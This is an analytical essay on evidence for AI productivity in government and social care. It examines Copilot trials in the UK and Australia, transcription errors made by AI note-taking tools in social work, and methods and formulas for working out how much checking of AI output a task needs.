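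The replies may also be wrong. To estimate how much time Copilot saved on a briefing, people have to imagine writing it without Copilot. They may remember the long report Copilot summarised in seconds and forget the prompts that produced nothing useful. The survey didn't ask separately about time spent checking and correcting its output, so it isn't clear how many people subtracted that time.

GDS advises readers to consider the figure alongside other research on what self-reported savings are worth. It also says it could not identify how staff spent the time they saved.

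### Australia's hour a day

Australia ran an earlier trial of Copilot, from January to June 2024, with more than 5,765 licences (*Executive summary*, Digital Transformation Agency). Agencies chose the participants or let staff volunteer, and 831 people answered the final survey (*Appendix B*, Digital Transformation Agency). Participants estimated that Copilot saved them about an hour a day on summarising information and another hour on first drafts (*Productivity*, Digital Transformation Agency).

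The Digital Transformation Agency calls these estimates a likely upper bound, because they assume that staff do each task every day. That assumption is unrealistic, since the savings listed for seven activities add up to more than five hours a day and only a third of participants used Copilot daily.

The agency also expects that participants were more positive about Copilot than their colleagues were. Before they started, 73% of those surveyed were optimistic about it. Service delivery staff make up about a quarter of Australia's public service but gave only about 5% of the survey responses, so the results are weak evidence about staff who deal with the public.

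Participants said they almost always had to edit Copilot's drafts, and many searched its output for hallucinations, sometimes by reading the whole document. For most activities, between 3% and 7% said that Copilot added time, and the share was highest for slides. The agency concluded that checking and editing had reduced the savings, but it didn't measure by how much.

### What the Department for Business and Trade subtracted

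*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) describes a smaller trial that recorded time in a better way. The department gave out 1,000 licences for October to December 2024, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to staff it picked at random. It then asked everyone to keep a diary for a week. For each use of Copilot, they recorded how long the task took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output, and whether they would otherwise have done the task at all.

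The last two questions made a big difference. If someone spent half an hour on an image and then didn't use it, the analysts counted that half hour as lost. They also counted time spent on tasks as lost if people took them on only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Hours saved per use, as recorded | Hours saved after both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
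| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The figures for images and scheduling are based on only 22 and 14 uses. But if you multiply the average for each task by how often people recorded it, the corrections remove more than half of the total saving, leaving about two hours per person over the week, or roughly 25 minutes a day.

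This is close to the cross-government figure but has the same weakness. Only 300 people returned a usable diary, and volunteers were about twice as likely to do so as staff picked at random. However, the corrections may sometimes be too harsh. They count a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted as wasted time, even if a colleague found it useful.

The diaries should include time spent correcting output, because people recorded how long the whole task took. They can't include time a colleague later spent finding and fixing errors. The department asked whether checking took more or less time than usual. Checking took less time for 51% of emails, but more for 30% of presentations and 29% of code reviews. Quicker checking isn't always a good sign, since some interviewees said they didn't review output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

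When the department asked respondents whether Copilot had ever given them false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% said yes and 43% said no. Most of the others were unsure or didn't answer. Anyone who had missed an error would have answered no, so the share who received one is probably higher than 22%.

To test the diaries, researchers watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Another analyst then scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

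| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each average comes from only two or three people, so one unusually slow or careless person could explain any of these differences. The slides still illustrate a problem with counting minutes, because they would appear in a diary as a saving of nearly eight minutes even though someone would later have to find and correct the mistakes.

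The department found no evidence that time savings had improved productivity, and six colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) put this in its headline but left out the caveat that productivity was "not a key aim" of the evaluation and that the department had collected little data on it. The trial therefore doesn't show that productivity stayed the same.

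### What a comparison group added at Work and Pensions

Only one of these four trials, run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), compared users with a large group of non-users. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) covers October 2024 to March 2025, when 3,549 staff had licences. They worked in central offices, not Jobcentres, and got their licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often through a manager or colleague.

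The department surveyed all staff with Copilot and received 1,716 replies. It also surveyed a sample of staff without Copilot, of whom 2,535 replied. Both groups reported on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Analysts estimated the difference between the groups after adjusting for job, grade, age, interest in AI and other characteristics. Their main estimate was that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

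The 19-minute figure is the average estimated saving per task, not per day. Savings for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. Someone who did all eight every day would save 155 minutes, or more than two and a half hours. Yet when the department asked users directly, only 30% said that Copilot saved them over an hour a day. The 19-minute figure measures something different from the 26 minutes in the cross-government trial, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

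The result also depends heavily on adjusting for interest in AI. The unadjusted difference between the groups was 10 minutes. Adjusting for job, grade, age, gender and health made it 11 or 12, and adding interest in AI raised it to 19. The Department for Work and Pensions argues that people interested in AI spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they like refining their emails, so a simple comparison understates how much time Copilot saves them.

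That could be right. But the department asked users about their initial interest in Copilot after they had used it for months, and those who enjoyed it may have remembered being more interested than they were. Adjusting for those answers could then distort the result. The published margin of error, about three minutes either way, doesn't account for this.

The missing baseline is a more general problem. If the volunteers already wrote emails ten minutes a day faster than their colleagues, a survey that started after they got Copilot would include those ten minutes in the tool's savings. The department could have avoided most of this problem by surveying everyone beforehand or, better still, by choosing at random which volunteers got Copilot.

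Users also had a reason to give favourable answers. They filled in the survey in February, when they could expect to lose their licences at the end of March, and 77% were "extremely interested" in keeping them. The department acknowledges that this may have influenced the time savings they reported.

DWP did not measure checking time separately. The comparison accounts for it if people included it in the task times they reported, but the survey doesn't show whether they did. In interviews, most users said they reviewed and edited Copilot's output, and a few said that verifying it could cancel out the saving. One decided that doing the job by hand from the start would have been better.

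### What happens when researchers measure the time

A large trial in private industry avoided several of these problems. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly given Copilot. It used Microsoft's activity records to measure how long they spent in each program over six months. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, but the random assignment makes this better evidence than any of the government surveys.

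Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, or about 16 minutes a day. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week for those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The time people spent in meetings did not change significantly, even though they used Copilot most in meetings. They may have finished documents somewhat faster, but they did not write significantly more of them.

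Saving 16 minutes a day on email alone makes the UK's 26 minutes seem more plausible. But the size of the saving depends on how researchers define time spent on email. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a related study, counted only the time people spent reading messages and found a saving of 12 minutes a week. Dillon and colleagues timed whole email sessions, which end only after 15 minutes without opening another message. Copilot users tended to handle email in fewer, longer blocks, which would reduce total session time even if reading took just as long, though fewer interruptions are also a benefit.

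Even the larger measured saving is well below some official hopes. A UK government press release cited Alan Turing Institute research suggesting that AI could cut the time civil servants spend on email by over 70%. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, having a licence cut that time by about 11%, and regular use cut it by 31%.

The activity records can't show whether people did better work or more of it. Dillon and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that widespread use of chatbots at work had no measurable effect on earnings or working hours. Output may still have risen, but the finding is a reason to check before assuming that it did.

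The government trials have the same gap. If 20,000 civil servants really saved 26 minutes a day, they would free up the working time of more than 1,100 full-time staff. A department could look for this in faster replies to letters, shorter backlogs or less overtime, but none of the trials measured these. At DWP, 89% of those who saved time said they used it for other work tasks. At Business and Trade, some interviewees mentioned strategic work, while others mentioned training or a lunchtime walk.

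### The case for buying it anyway

Copilot doesn't have to save much time to be worth its price. The Australian Treasury (2025) ran a 14-week trial with 218 staff. Collins, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn't treasured by Australian government*, quotes its conclusion that the licences could pay for themselves if staff moved about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks. That is a tenth of what British users reported, so there could still be a case for buying licences even if the British survey exaggerated the saving tenfold.

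This is a good argument, but it depends on staff using the 13 minutes for something more valuable. About 40% of participants in the wider Australian trial said they had been able to do so. Departments also have to pay for training and support, and deal with the consequences of errors that nobody catches.

Some benefits have little to do with speed. A user at Business and Trade with a hearing disability said they could now relax enough in a meeting to take a sip of water, because they could catch up on anything they missed. A colleague with ADHD said Copilot had "levelled the playing field". Neurodiverse staff in that trial were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. The department compared many groups, so this difference could be due to chance, and the interviews are more persuasive. A department could reasonably buy licences for these staff even if they saved no time.

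Job satisfaction may also have improved. DWP estimated that Copilot raised it by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, and 65% of users said they felt more fulfilled at work. Many said writing, taking notes or absorbing a long document took less mental effort. But again there was no baseline, and people who volunteer to try new software may already have been happier in their jobs.

### Newer evidence

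All four trials tested Copilot as it was in 2024 or early 2025. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the poor results for spreadsheets and slides may be out of date. Better models should also reduce the time people spend on corrections, but they don't make self-reported savings more reliable.

A more recent survey covers ordinary staff as well as enthusiasts. In autumn 2025, 343,961 British civil servants answered the annual People Survey, which asked for the first time how much time AI tools saved them. In the middle-ranked organisation, 27% said AI saved them an hour or more a week (Civil Service, 2026). Dunton (2026) reports in *People Survey 2025* that the figure was 57% at DSIT and at least half at Business and Trade.

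At DWP the figure was only 22%. In that department's Copilot trial, 63% of users had reported saving at least half an hour a *day*. The two groups differ a lot, because the trial left out DWP's many Jobcentre staff who spend their days in appointments, and the People Survey includes people who rarely or never use AI. But the contrast shows why a minister can't multiply the saving that volunteers report by the whole workforce.

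In *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026), a senior official interviewed under a pseudonym said there was still no good evidence that Copilot's productivity benefits justified its cost. The official, who has run AI programmes in several departments, thought AI worked better on specific, bounded jobs.

Bowie also describes Justice Transcribe, a newer tool that the Ministry of Justice developed to replace note-taking in probation meetings. Between October 2025 and February 2026 it summarised more than 150,000 meetings and reportedly saved over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes per meeting. Bowie doesn't explain how the saving was measured, or whether the figure allows for the time officers spend checking each summary.

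## What happens when AI writes the case record?

The ten minutes per meeting that Justice Transcribe reportedly saves probation officers is a "broad operational assumption" suggested by a team in the prison and probation service, according to the July edition of the Ministry of Justice's *Justice transcribe report* (2026). Multiplying that by 1.2 million meetings gives about 200,000 hours. The ministry also forecasts a saving of 450,000 hours a year, which the June edition of the *Justice transcribe report* (2026) describes as "not a measure of observed time saved". According to Scottish Legal News, the National Audit Office gave the 450,000-hour estimate in a case study in October. How long officers spend correcting the summaries is still unclear.

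Many British social workers use similar tools. The best known is Magic Notes, made by Beam. According to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, 85 UK councils use it. An uncorrected error in a social work record can do lasting harm, because others may rely on it for years when they make decisions about a child or a vulnerable adult.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, published the fullest British study of these tools in social work, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented its findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, described his council's experience with Magic Notes at the same event.

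### From a conversation to a case note

Newcastle City Council's public record for Magic Notes sets out the usual steps. Staff record a conversation, and the tool produces a draft transcript and a summary. Staff edit these and copy them into the council's case management system.

Errors can enter at each step. Suppose a mother tells a social worker, "My sister was suicidal last year. I'm exhausted, but I'm not like that." A baby is crying, so the recording is poor.

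The first risk is in the transcript. Speech recognition used to leave gaps or nonsense where it could not make out the words. Many newer tools use a language model to work out what the speaker probably said, which makes them more accurate overall but means that a wrong guess reads like real speech. For example, a tool might turn "My sister was suicidal" into "I was suicidal". Fortune (2024) reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, once added a nonexistent medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Whisper has newer rivals, but difficult recordings are still common in social work. Bruff mentioned noisy hospitals and families shouting over each other, as well as academic evidence that the tools can do worse with some accents and speech impediments.

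A perfect transcript can still lead to a bad summary. The tool might shorten the mother's words to "Mother reports exhaustion and suicidal thoughts", leaving out the sister and the denial. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, warns that errors may be harder to see in summaries than in transcripts. A summary reads smoothly even when it is wrong, whereas a garbled sentence in a transcript looks odd.

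The case note template also affects what goes on file. Morgan said that Magic Notes' general meeting template keeps remarks about the weather and football, while the formal supervision template drops them. A template with a heading for risks might move the mother's supposed suicidal thoughts to the top of the page. Bruff described the opposite problem, a document that dwelt on things like the weather or pets when the social worker wanted it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child.

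If a family objects to being recorded, some social workers dictate their recollections to the tool in the car after the visit. The audio can then confirm what the social worker dictated, but not what the family said.

### Why these errors are hard to catch

To check an AI summary of what a mother said at home, a social worker has to rely on memory or the recording, whereas a caseworker who doubts an answer about benefits can look up the rule. Memory fades quickly, especially after several visits in a day, and a fluent summary may influence what the social worker remembers.

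Playing back the whole recording is more reliable but takes as long as the visit did. If a social worker would need 40 minutes to write up an hour's visit by hand, replaying it takes more time than the tool can save. The social worker can instead search the transcript for serious statements and replay only those passages. This should catch an invented reference to suicide, but it won't reveal that the summary left out a child's remark about being afraid.

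Later readers, such as a new social worker or a judge, weren't at the visit and have little reason to doubt a clear statement in an official file. Dumfries and Galloway asks first-line managers to check that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. This should remove generic wording, but a manager who wasn't at the visit either cannot spot an invented fact that sounds plausible. The check may even make the problem worse, because later readers have less reason to question a record that no longer looks like AI output.

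### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The institute's researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools. The interviews covered 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care.

Most interviewees said the tools saved them time. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. The savings let some of them work normal hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they weren't taking notes.

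Even enthusiasts had seen errors, including wrong names and invented text. In the most serious example, the AI wrote that a person had symptoms of suicidal ideation, although nobody had mentioned this in the recorded conversation. The social worker noticed and removed it before the record went into the council's system. This check depended on one person reading carefully and remembering the conversation.

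Other social workers may not have caught it, because their checking habits varied widely. Some checked each document line by line, which took so long that they saved no time. Others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the system. The workers who reported the largest time savings may be those who checked least, which may explain much of the variation in reported savings.

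No participant reported errors remaining in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. People can't report errors they have missed, so colleagues' reports are probably more reliable.

The institute found that social workers "assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools", as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Councils and suppliers expected social workers to do the checking, and the workers accepted this as part of their professional duty. The institute also warned that they could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in AI-generated notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. It is reasonable to hold professionals responsible for records they have approved, but Bruff found little agreement on what a proper check involves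 and little guidance from institutions. Ben Green's concern that front-line staff will take the blame for a tool's failures therefore seems justified.

These interviews are good evidence that serious errors occur and that social workers check in very different ways, but they can't show how common the errors or the quick checks are. The researchers mostly spoke to people who used the tools, so they probably heard less from those who had tried one and given up. The time savings are also the interviewees' own estimates. Bruff acknowledged that nobody can say how often errors get into care records, because councils evaluate the tools separately and tend to measure efficiency.

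### What councils have measured

Councils report large savings from their own pilots. The figures below come from Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services*, Somerset Council, Morgan's talk and, for Kingston in London, a report by the children's charity Coram (2025).

| Council | Reported saving with Magic Notes |
|---|---|
| **Swindon** | Writing up a Care Act assessment fell from 4 hours to 1 hour 30 minutes |
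| **Kingston** | Writing up a supervision meeting fell from 40 minutes to under 10 |
| **Somerset** | Practitioners saved around 11 hours a week in a pilot with 20 staff |
| **Dumfries and Galloway** | Staff in one team saved up to 9 hours a week |

Writing an assessment from notes is slow, so a tool could plausibly save a lot of time, and Swindon's remaining 90 minutes allow time for editing. But all four councils were assessing a tool they hoped would relieve overworked staff, and Somerset's figure comes from practitioners' own reports. Colorado's randomised trial found almost no saving for a tool that all its users rated useful, so the councils' results need a similar trial.

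Swindon council also says that its average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 35, an oddly large drop. Morgan said some of his staff thought that taking notes by hand took up 30% to 40% of certain complex meetings. Even at 40%, removing the note-taking would only shorten a 90-minute conversation to 54 minutes. Perhaps the cases in the trial were simpler, or social workers covered less. A shorter conversation isn't obviously better for a disabled person explaining what help they need.

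Kingston also reported that its transcripts were over 96% accurate, against a target of 85%. If that is the share of words the tool got right, an hour of conversation at 150 words a minute, or 9,000 words, could still contain up to 360 errors. Most would be harmless, but one could be a missing "not". The figure also covers only the transcripts, while later readers usually rely on the case note.

Research commissioned by Beam found that practitioners spent less time on recording and assessments. It also found inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions that sometimes took a long time to correct, according to Community Care. As the supplier, Beam has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults, so this is fairly strong evidence that correction time matters.

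Evaluation has been weak outside Britain too. Ontario's auditor general found that medical note-taking tools were inadequately evaluated and had accuracy problems and hallucinations during testing, according to the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). A government official disputed how serious the problems were.

A council could get much better evidence by choosing at random which visits staff write up with the tool, and timing all the work, including corrections. With the families' consent, it could record every visit and have a second social worker compare the finished notes with the audio. If six of 200 AI-drafted notes had a serious error, the estimated error rate would be 3%, give or take about two percentage points. Handwritten notes would need the same check, because people also forget and mishear things. Morgan said his own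 notes became shorter and less detailed as his workload grew, so AI-drafted records could contain some invented details and still be better overall.

Morgan doesn't want to use the saved time to give his staff more cases, but he said some other areas had seen it as an opportunity to do that. Heavier caseloads would leave less time for checking, and errors might not be found until much later.

### Keeping the recording

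*Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports the legal charity JUSTICE's argument that deleting the audio could be "a fatal flaw" in the safeguards when a family disputes a record in court. If a council's evidence says a mother mentioned suicidal thoughts and she denies it, the judge needs the recording to settle the matter. JUSTICE says some tools delete recordings within 30 days as standard.

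The loss can also harm councils. A parent who did say something damaging could falsely blame the AI, knowing there is no recording to prove otherwise.

Councils can choose longer periods. Dumfries and Galloway normally has Beam delete recordings after 90 days, though staff can ask for earlier deletion. That gives staff plenty of time to finish a note, but may not be long enough for a court case. Care proceedings in England are supposed to finish within 26 weeks, and many take longer.

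Keeping every recording indefinitely would create other problems, because the recordings contain intimate conversations, some of them with children. One compromise would be to delete most recordings after a few months but keep any that relate to a court case, a complaint or a disputed note. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree on a standard. Criminal justice has already moved in this direction. In their joint procedure, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service stress the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it.

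### Other safeguards

Councils could also label AI-written text. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants decision-makers to be able to identify AI use more easily, and recommends that councils list their tools in the government's public register of algorithms. Newcastle has published a record there, but a judge couldn't use it to tell which notes the tool drafted. Councils could mark each of those notes with the date of the recording and the name of the person who edited the draft. If they also kept the original draft, the judge could see what that person changed.

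Requiring social workers to check AI-written notes the same day would cost agencies little, and they would still remember the conversation fairly well. There seems to be no trial of such a rule in social work. It would work only if managers left time for checking between visits, since a social worker with six notes to approve at 5pm will probably skim them.

The people described in a note could also help catch errors. The mother in the example would immediately spot the false statement about suicide if she received the note after the visit. Asylum claimants can already correct their interview records, though not the AI summaries. Social workers could not share every note in full, because some contain information about other people or concerns that could put a child at risk if a parent read them. But they could often share the part that reports what the person said.

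People seem to care whether someone checks AI-written notes. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with carers in England. They randomly varied whether a social worker in an imaginary assessment took notes by hand, used AI and checked the summary, or used AI with no mention of a check. Carers' attitudes were much worse when the AI scenario didn't mention a check. When it did, they rated AI above handwritten notes on some measures, such as transparency, but below them on privacy. The scenario didn't show how careful the check was, so a two-minute skim might win the same approval as a line-by-line review.

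Some organisations have restricted the tools. Bruff said certain councils ban them for statutory work, and some police forces don't allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children. Dumfries and Galloway permits wider use but requires staff to edit every note and copy it into the case system themselves. Morgan said he would refuse to use Magic Notes if it could enter information directly. Other councils are considering automating the copying, which would save a little time but remove a natural point for staff to stop and check the note.

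National bodies have been slower to set standards. Some participants in a discussion reported by Social Work England, the profession's regulator, worried that detailed guidance would soon be out of date or would weaken social workers' accountability for their own use of AI. In November 2026 the government published the first national guidance for children's and adults' social care in England, but it is non-statutory, according to the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), promotes Swindon's time savings but gives no error rate. It also gives the length of the shortened assessment conversation as 30 minutes, while Swindon's own figure is 35.

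A shared system for reporting errors would be especially useful because 85 councils use the same product, Magic Notes. If it regularly confused speakers in noisy homes, each council might treat its own few cases as isolated mistakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a national centre to gather evidence on public sector AI, and that centre could run the system. Voluntary reports would not be enough. The Home Office's feedback inbox received only seven, while its specialists' checks suggested that thousands of asylum summaries were faulty. Councils would also need to compare a random sample of notes with the recordings before deleting the audio.

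## How much checking does a task need?

Few institutions have told social workers how much checking an AI-written note needs. For many tasks, an agency can work this out by measuring six things. Suppose a council uses AI to draft letters about the imaginary Winter Heating Grant:

| Symbol | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *t*₀ | Time to write a letter without AI | 30 minutes |
| *t*₁ | Time to produce a draft with AI | 5 minutes |
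| *c* | Average checking time per letter | 8 minutes |
| *e* | Share of drafts that contain an error | 10% |
| *d* | Share of those errors that checking catches | 70% |
| *r* | Time to repair an error that checking catches | 20 minutes |

The net saving per letter is *t*₀ − (*t*₁ + *c* + *e* × *d* × *r*). If staff check every letter, that is 30 − (5 + 8 + 1.4), or 15.6 minutes. The share of letters that still go out with errors is *e* × (1 − *d*), or 3%.

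If staff check only one letter in ten, picked at random, the average checking time falls to 0.8 minutes per letter, but they catch only 7% of all errors. The council then saves about 24 minutes per letter, and 9.3% of the letters it sends contain an error.

### When full review pays

For every 100 letters, full review takes 846 minutes more than checking one in ten and catches 6.3 more errors, which works out to about 134 minutes per extra error caught. Full review therefore saves time overall if a missed error takes more than 134 minutes to correct, which is quite likely if a complaint passes through a call handler, a caseworker and a manager.

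The figure is also 134 minutes if you compare full review with no checking, because every random check takes the same time and is equally likely to catch an error. Judged on staff time alone, the council should check either every letter or none. Checking one letter in ten at random can measure the error rate but does little to protect applicants. Checking only some letters makes sense as protection if staff can tell which are more likely to be wrong or to do harm.

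Agencies can also use the formula to see which tasks suit AI. In the example, the whole saving would disappear if a check took 23.6 minutes. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at AI in regulated firms, concludes that a tool is worth using even if staff check all its output, provided that checking is much quicker than doing the work, as in copying fields from a document. It isn't worth using when checking takes nearly as long as deciding. A caseworker can confirm a date of birth in seconds, but to check whether an applicant had a good reason for applying late, they have to read the file and think it through again.

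Longer checks catch more errors, but with diminishing returns. One simple model comes from Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*: a reviewer who searches steadily finds the same share of the remaining errors in each minute. If an 8-minute check catches 70%, the model gives these results for the council's letters:

| Check of every letter | Errors caught | Net saving per letter | Letters still wrong |
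|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 45% | 20.1 minutes | 5.5% |
| 8 minutes | 70% | 15.6 minutes | 3% |
| 16 minutes | 91% | 7.2 minutes | 0.9% |

Lengthening each check from 8 minutes to 16 takes about 400 more minutes of checking for each additional error caught. The model probably overestimates how many errors long checks catch, because a reviewer who doesn't know that a rule exists won't notice its absence however long they look.

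The example so far leaves out errors in the letters staff wrote without AI. Lijo compares the two ways of working with a "break-even defect cost", the time saved divided by the number of additional errors. If 1% of the old letters were wrong, AI with full review saves 1,560 minutes per 100 letters but lets through two more errors, so it is worthwhile as long as each additional error does less harm than losing 780 minutes, or 13 hours, of staff time. If 5% of the old letters were wrong, AI with full review saves time and also reduces errors. A 5% error rate is plausible, since Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of decisions in a US workers' compensation system contain errors.

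### What staff minutes leave out

The 134 minutes covers only the time staff spend on errors that come to light. If the council wrongly refuses a grant and the applicant never complains, staff spend no time repairing the mistake, so it counts as zero minutes.

Counting those errors wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the time saved goes to the council while the applicant loses the £300. A household with savings may hardly notice the loss, but a poorer one may have to turn off its heating in January. Magesh and colleagues mention a fraud detection system that Michigan introduced in 2013, long before generative AI. It falsely accused more than 20,000 benefit claimants, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. The hours officials later spent on those cases would be a poor measure of how much the accusations harmed people.

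Checking can also harm citizens by making them wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office where the same staff check AI output and handle the rest of the work, so each minute of review delays every case behind it. In the model, more review is justified when missed errors do more harm and when reviewers are better at catching them, but less is justified when the queue is long. An applicant without heating might reasonably prefer a letter this week with a 3% chance of an error to one next month with a 1% chance.

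It makes sense to decide first how many wrong letters are tolerable, with a stricter limit for serious errors, and then use the formula to find the shortest check that meets the limit. If the council's limit is 2%, the 8-minute check doesn't meet it, however much time it saves. On Lijo's model, a check of about 11 minutes would meet it and still save nearly 13 minutes. UK evaluators have official backing for not converting everything into money. According to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026), the government's revised evaluation handbook covers social costs and benefits that can't be given a monetary value.

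### Measuring the six numbers

The council has to measure how long the work takes before it introduces the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends planning this baseline early and considering a randomised trial before any weaker method.

A small team can run such a trial. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, 12 grant officers assess applications for 20 working days, and each day a random half of them use the AI. That gives 120 officer-days with the AI and 120 without. (The guidance lists 60 of each, apparently by mistake.) But officers who keep switching may work differently from those who settle into one routine.

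Errors are harder to measure than time. The same example uses successful appeals as an indirect sign that officers have wrongly rejected applications, but many people with a good case never appeal. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States, advises agencies not to rely on appeals alone, because appealed cases may not be typical.

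The council can get better figures from an error log and an audit. The ICO expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. For letters, the council should also record the draft, the corrected version and the minutes the correction took. Suppose reviewers corrected errors in 70 of 1,000 letters, and an audit of the letters sent out found that an estimated 30 were still wrong. The tool's error rate would be 10%, and reviewers would have caught 70% of its errors. The log alone would not show the 30 letters with errors that reviewers missed. Auditors should also count correct drafts that reviewers made worse, which the formula for residual error leaves out.

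### What a clean audit proves

If auditors check 300 random letters and find no errors, the council can be 95% confident that the error rate across all its letters is below about 1%. If 1% of the letters were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

More generally, if *n* random checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting on keyhole operations. In the published series they examined, no patient had died or lost a limb from a blood vessel injury, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

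The rule assumes that auditors find every error. If they miss 30%, the 1% limit rises to about 1.4%, so an auditor needs more time and better information than an ordinary reviewer. If they find three errors in the 300 letters, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%.

An agency can use the same rule to decide when to stop checking. If a missed error takes ten hours to fix, the 8-minute check saves time overall as long as more than about 2% of drafts are wrong. To be confident that the rate is lower, the council needs about 150 drafts in a row without an error. Lijo works through a stricter example that needs 352. The drafts have to be of the same kind and from the same version of the tool, so the council has to restart the count when it gets a new model.

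### Finding rare, serious errors

Suppose the council sends 50,000 letters a year, and 25 of them, or one in 2,000, give the wrong deadline for an appeal. An audit of 300 random letters has a 14% chance of including at least one of the 25. Raising that chance to 95% would mean checking about 6,000 letters, which would take 2,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

A targeted sample can be much smaller if the council has some idea which letters are likely to contain errors. If 20 of the 25 bad letters are among the 1,000 about late claims, checking 150 late-claim letters gives at least a 95% chance of finding a bad one. ACUS warns that targeted selection can miss problems nobody suspected, and recommends combining several methods where resources allow. For example, the council might check 150 late-claim letters and 150 others.

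It would then have to weight the results. If 6 of the 150 late-claim letters and 3 of the 150 others were wrong, the raw error rate would be 3%. But late claims are only 2% of the letters, so the rate for all letters is about 2%.

Software can help choose what to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated ways for US states to catch caseworkers' errors before food benefits go out. One method used a statistical model to rank cases by risk. Another added AI flags that pointed reviewers to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that didn't match the payslip. Under the main assumptions, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

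The advantage comes from the assumed quality of the flags. If checking a flag takes 5 minutes, 80% of flags identify real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those errors, each corrected error takes about 8 minutes. Chohlas-Wood found that the advantage held under many other assumptions, but notes that nobody has yet shown how well generative AI finds these errors in practice. Generative AI also can't flag a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file points to it.

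### Setting limits and testing again

The council should write down its error limit before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a tool and measures 93% accuracy will be tempted to decide that 93% is enough. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for UK public bodies, recommends recording performance targets at the planning stage, including the maximum acceptable error rate. The ICO also wants the test plan to include the sampling method and sample size. Limits should differ by type of question, because the SNAP experiment implied that a tool needs to be far more accurate to help caseworkers with easy questions than with hard ones.

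SNAP shows how an error limit can work and how it can go wrong. State auditors intensively review a random sample of cases, and from October 2027 a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. Chohlas-Wood reports that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid paying. The auditors sample only households that receive benefits, so they miss people the state wrongly turned away. Magesh and colleagues cite a finding that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. An agency that audits only its payments could meet its limit by refusing more people.

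Boban recommends testing again whenever the model, its data or the surrounding software changes. A change in policy should also trigger a test. If the council raises its income limit from £20,000 to £22,000, a tool that hasn't changed may start giving wrong answers.

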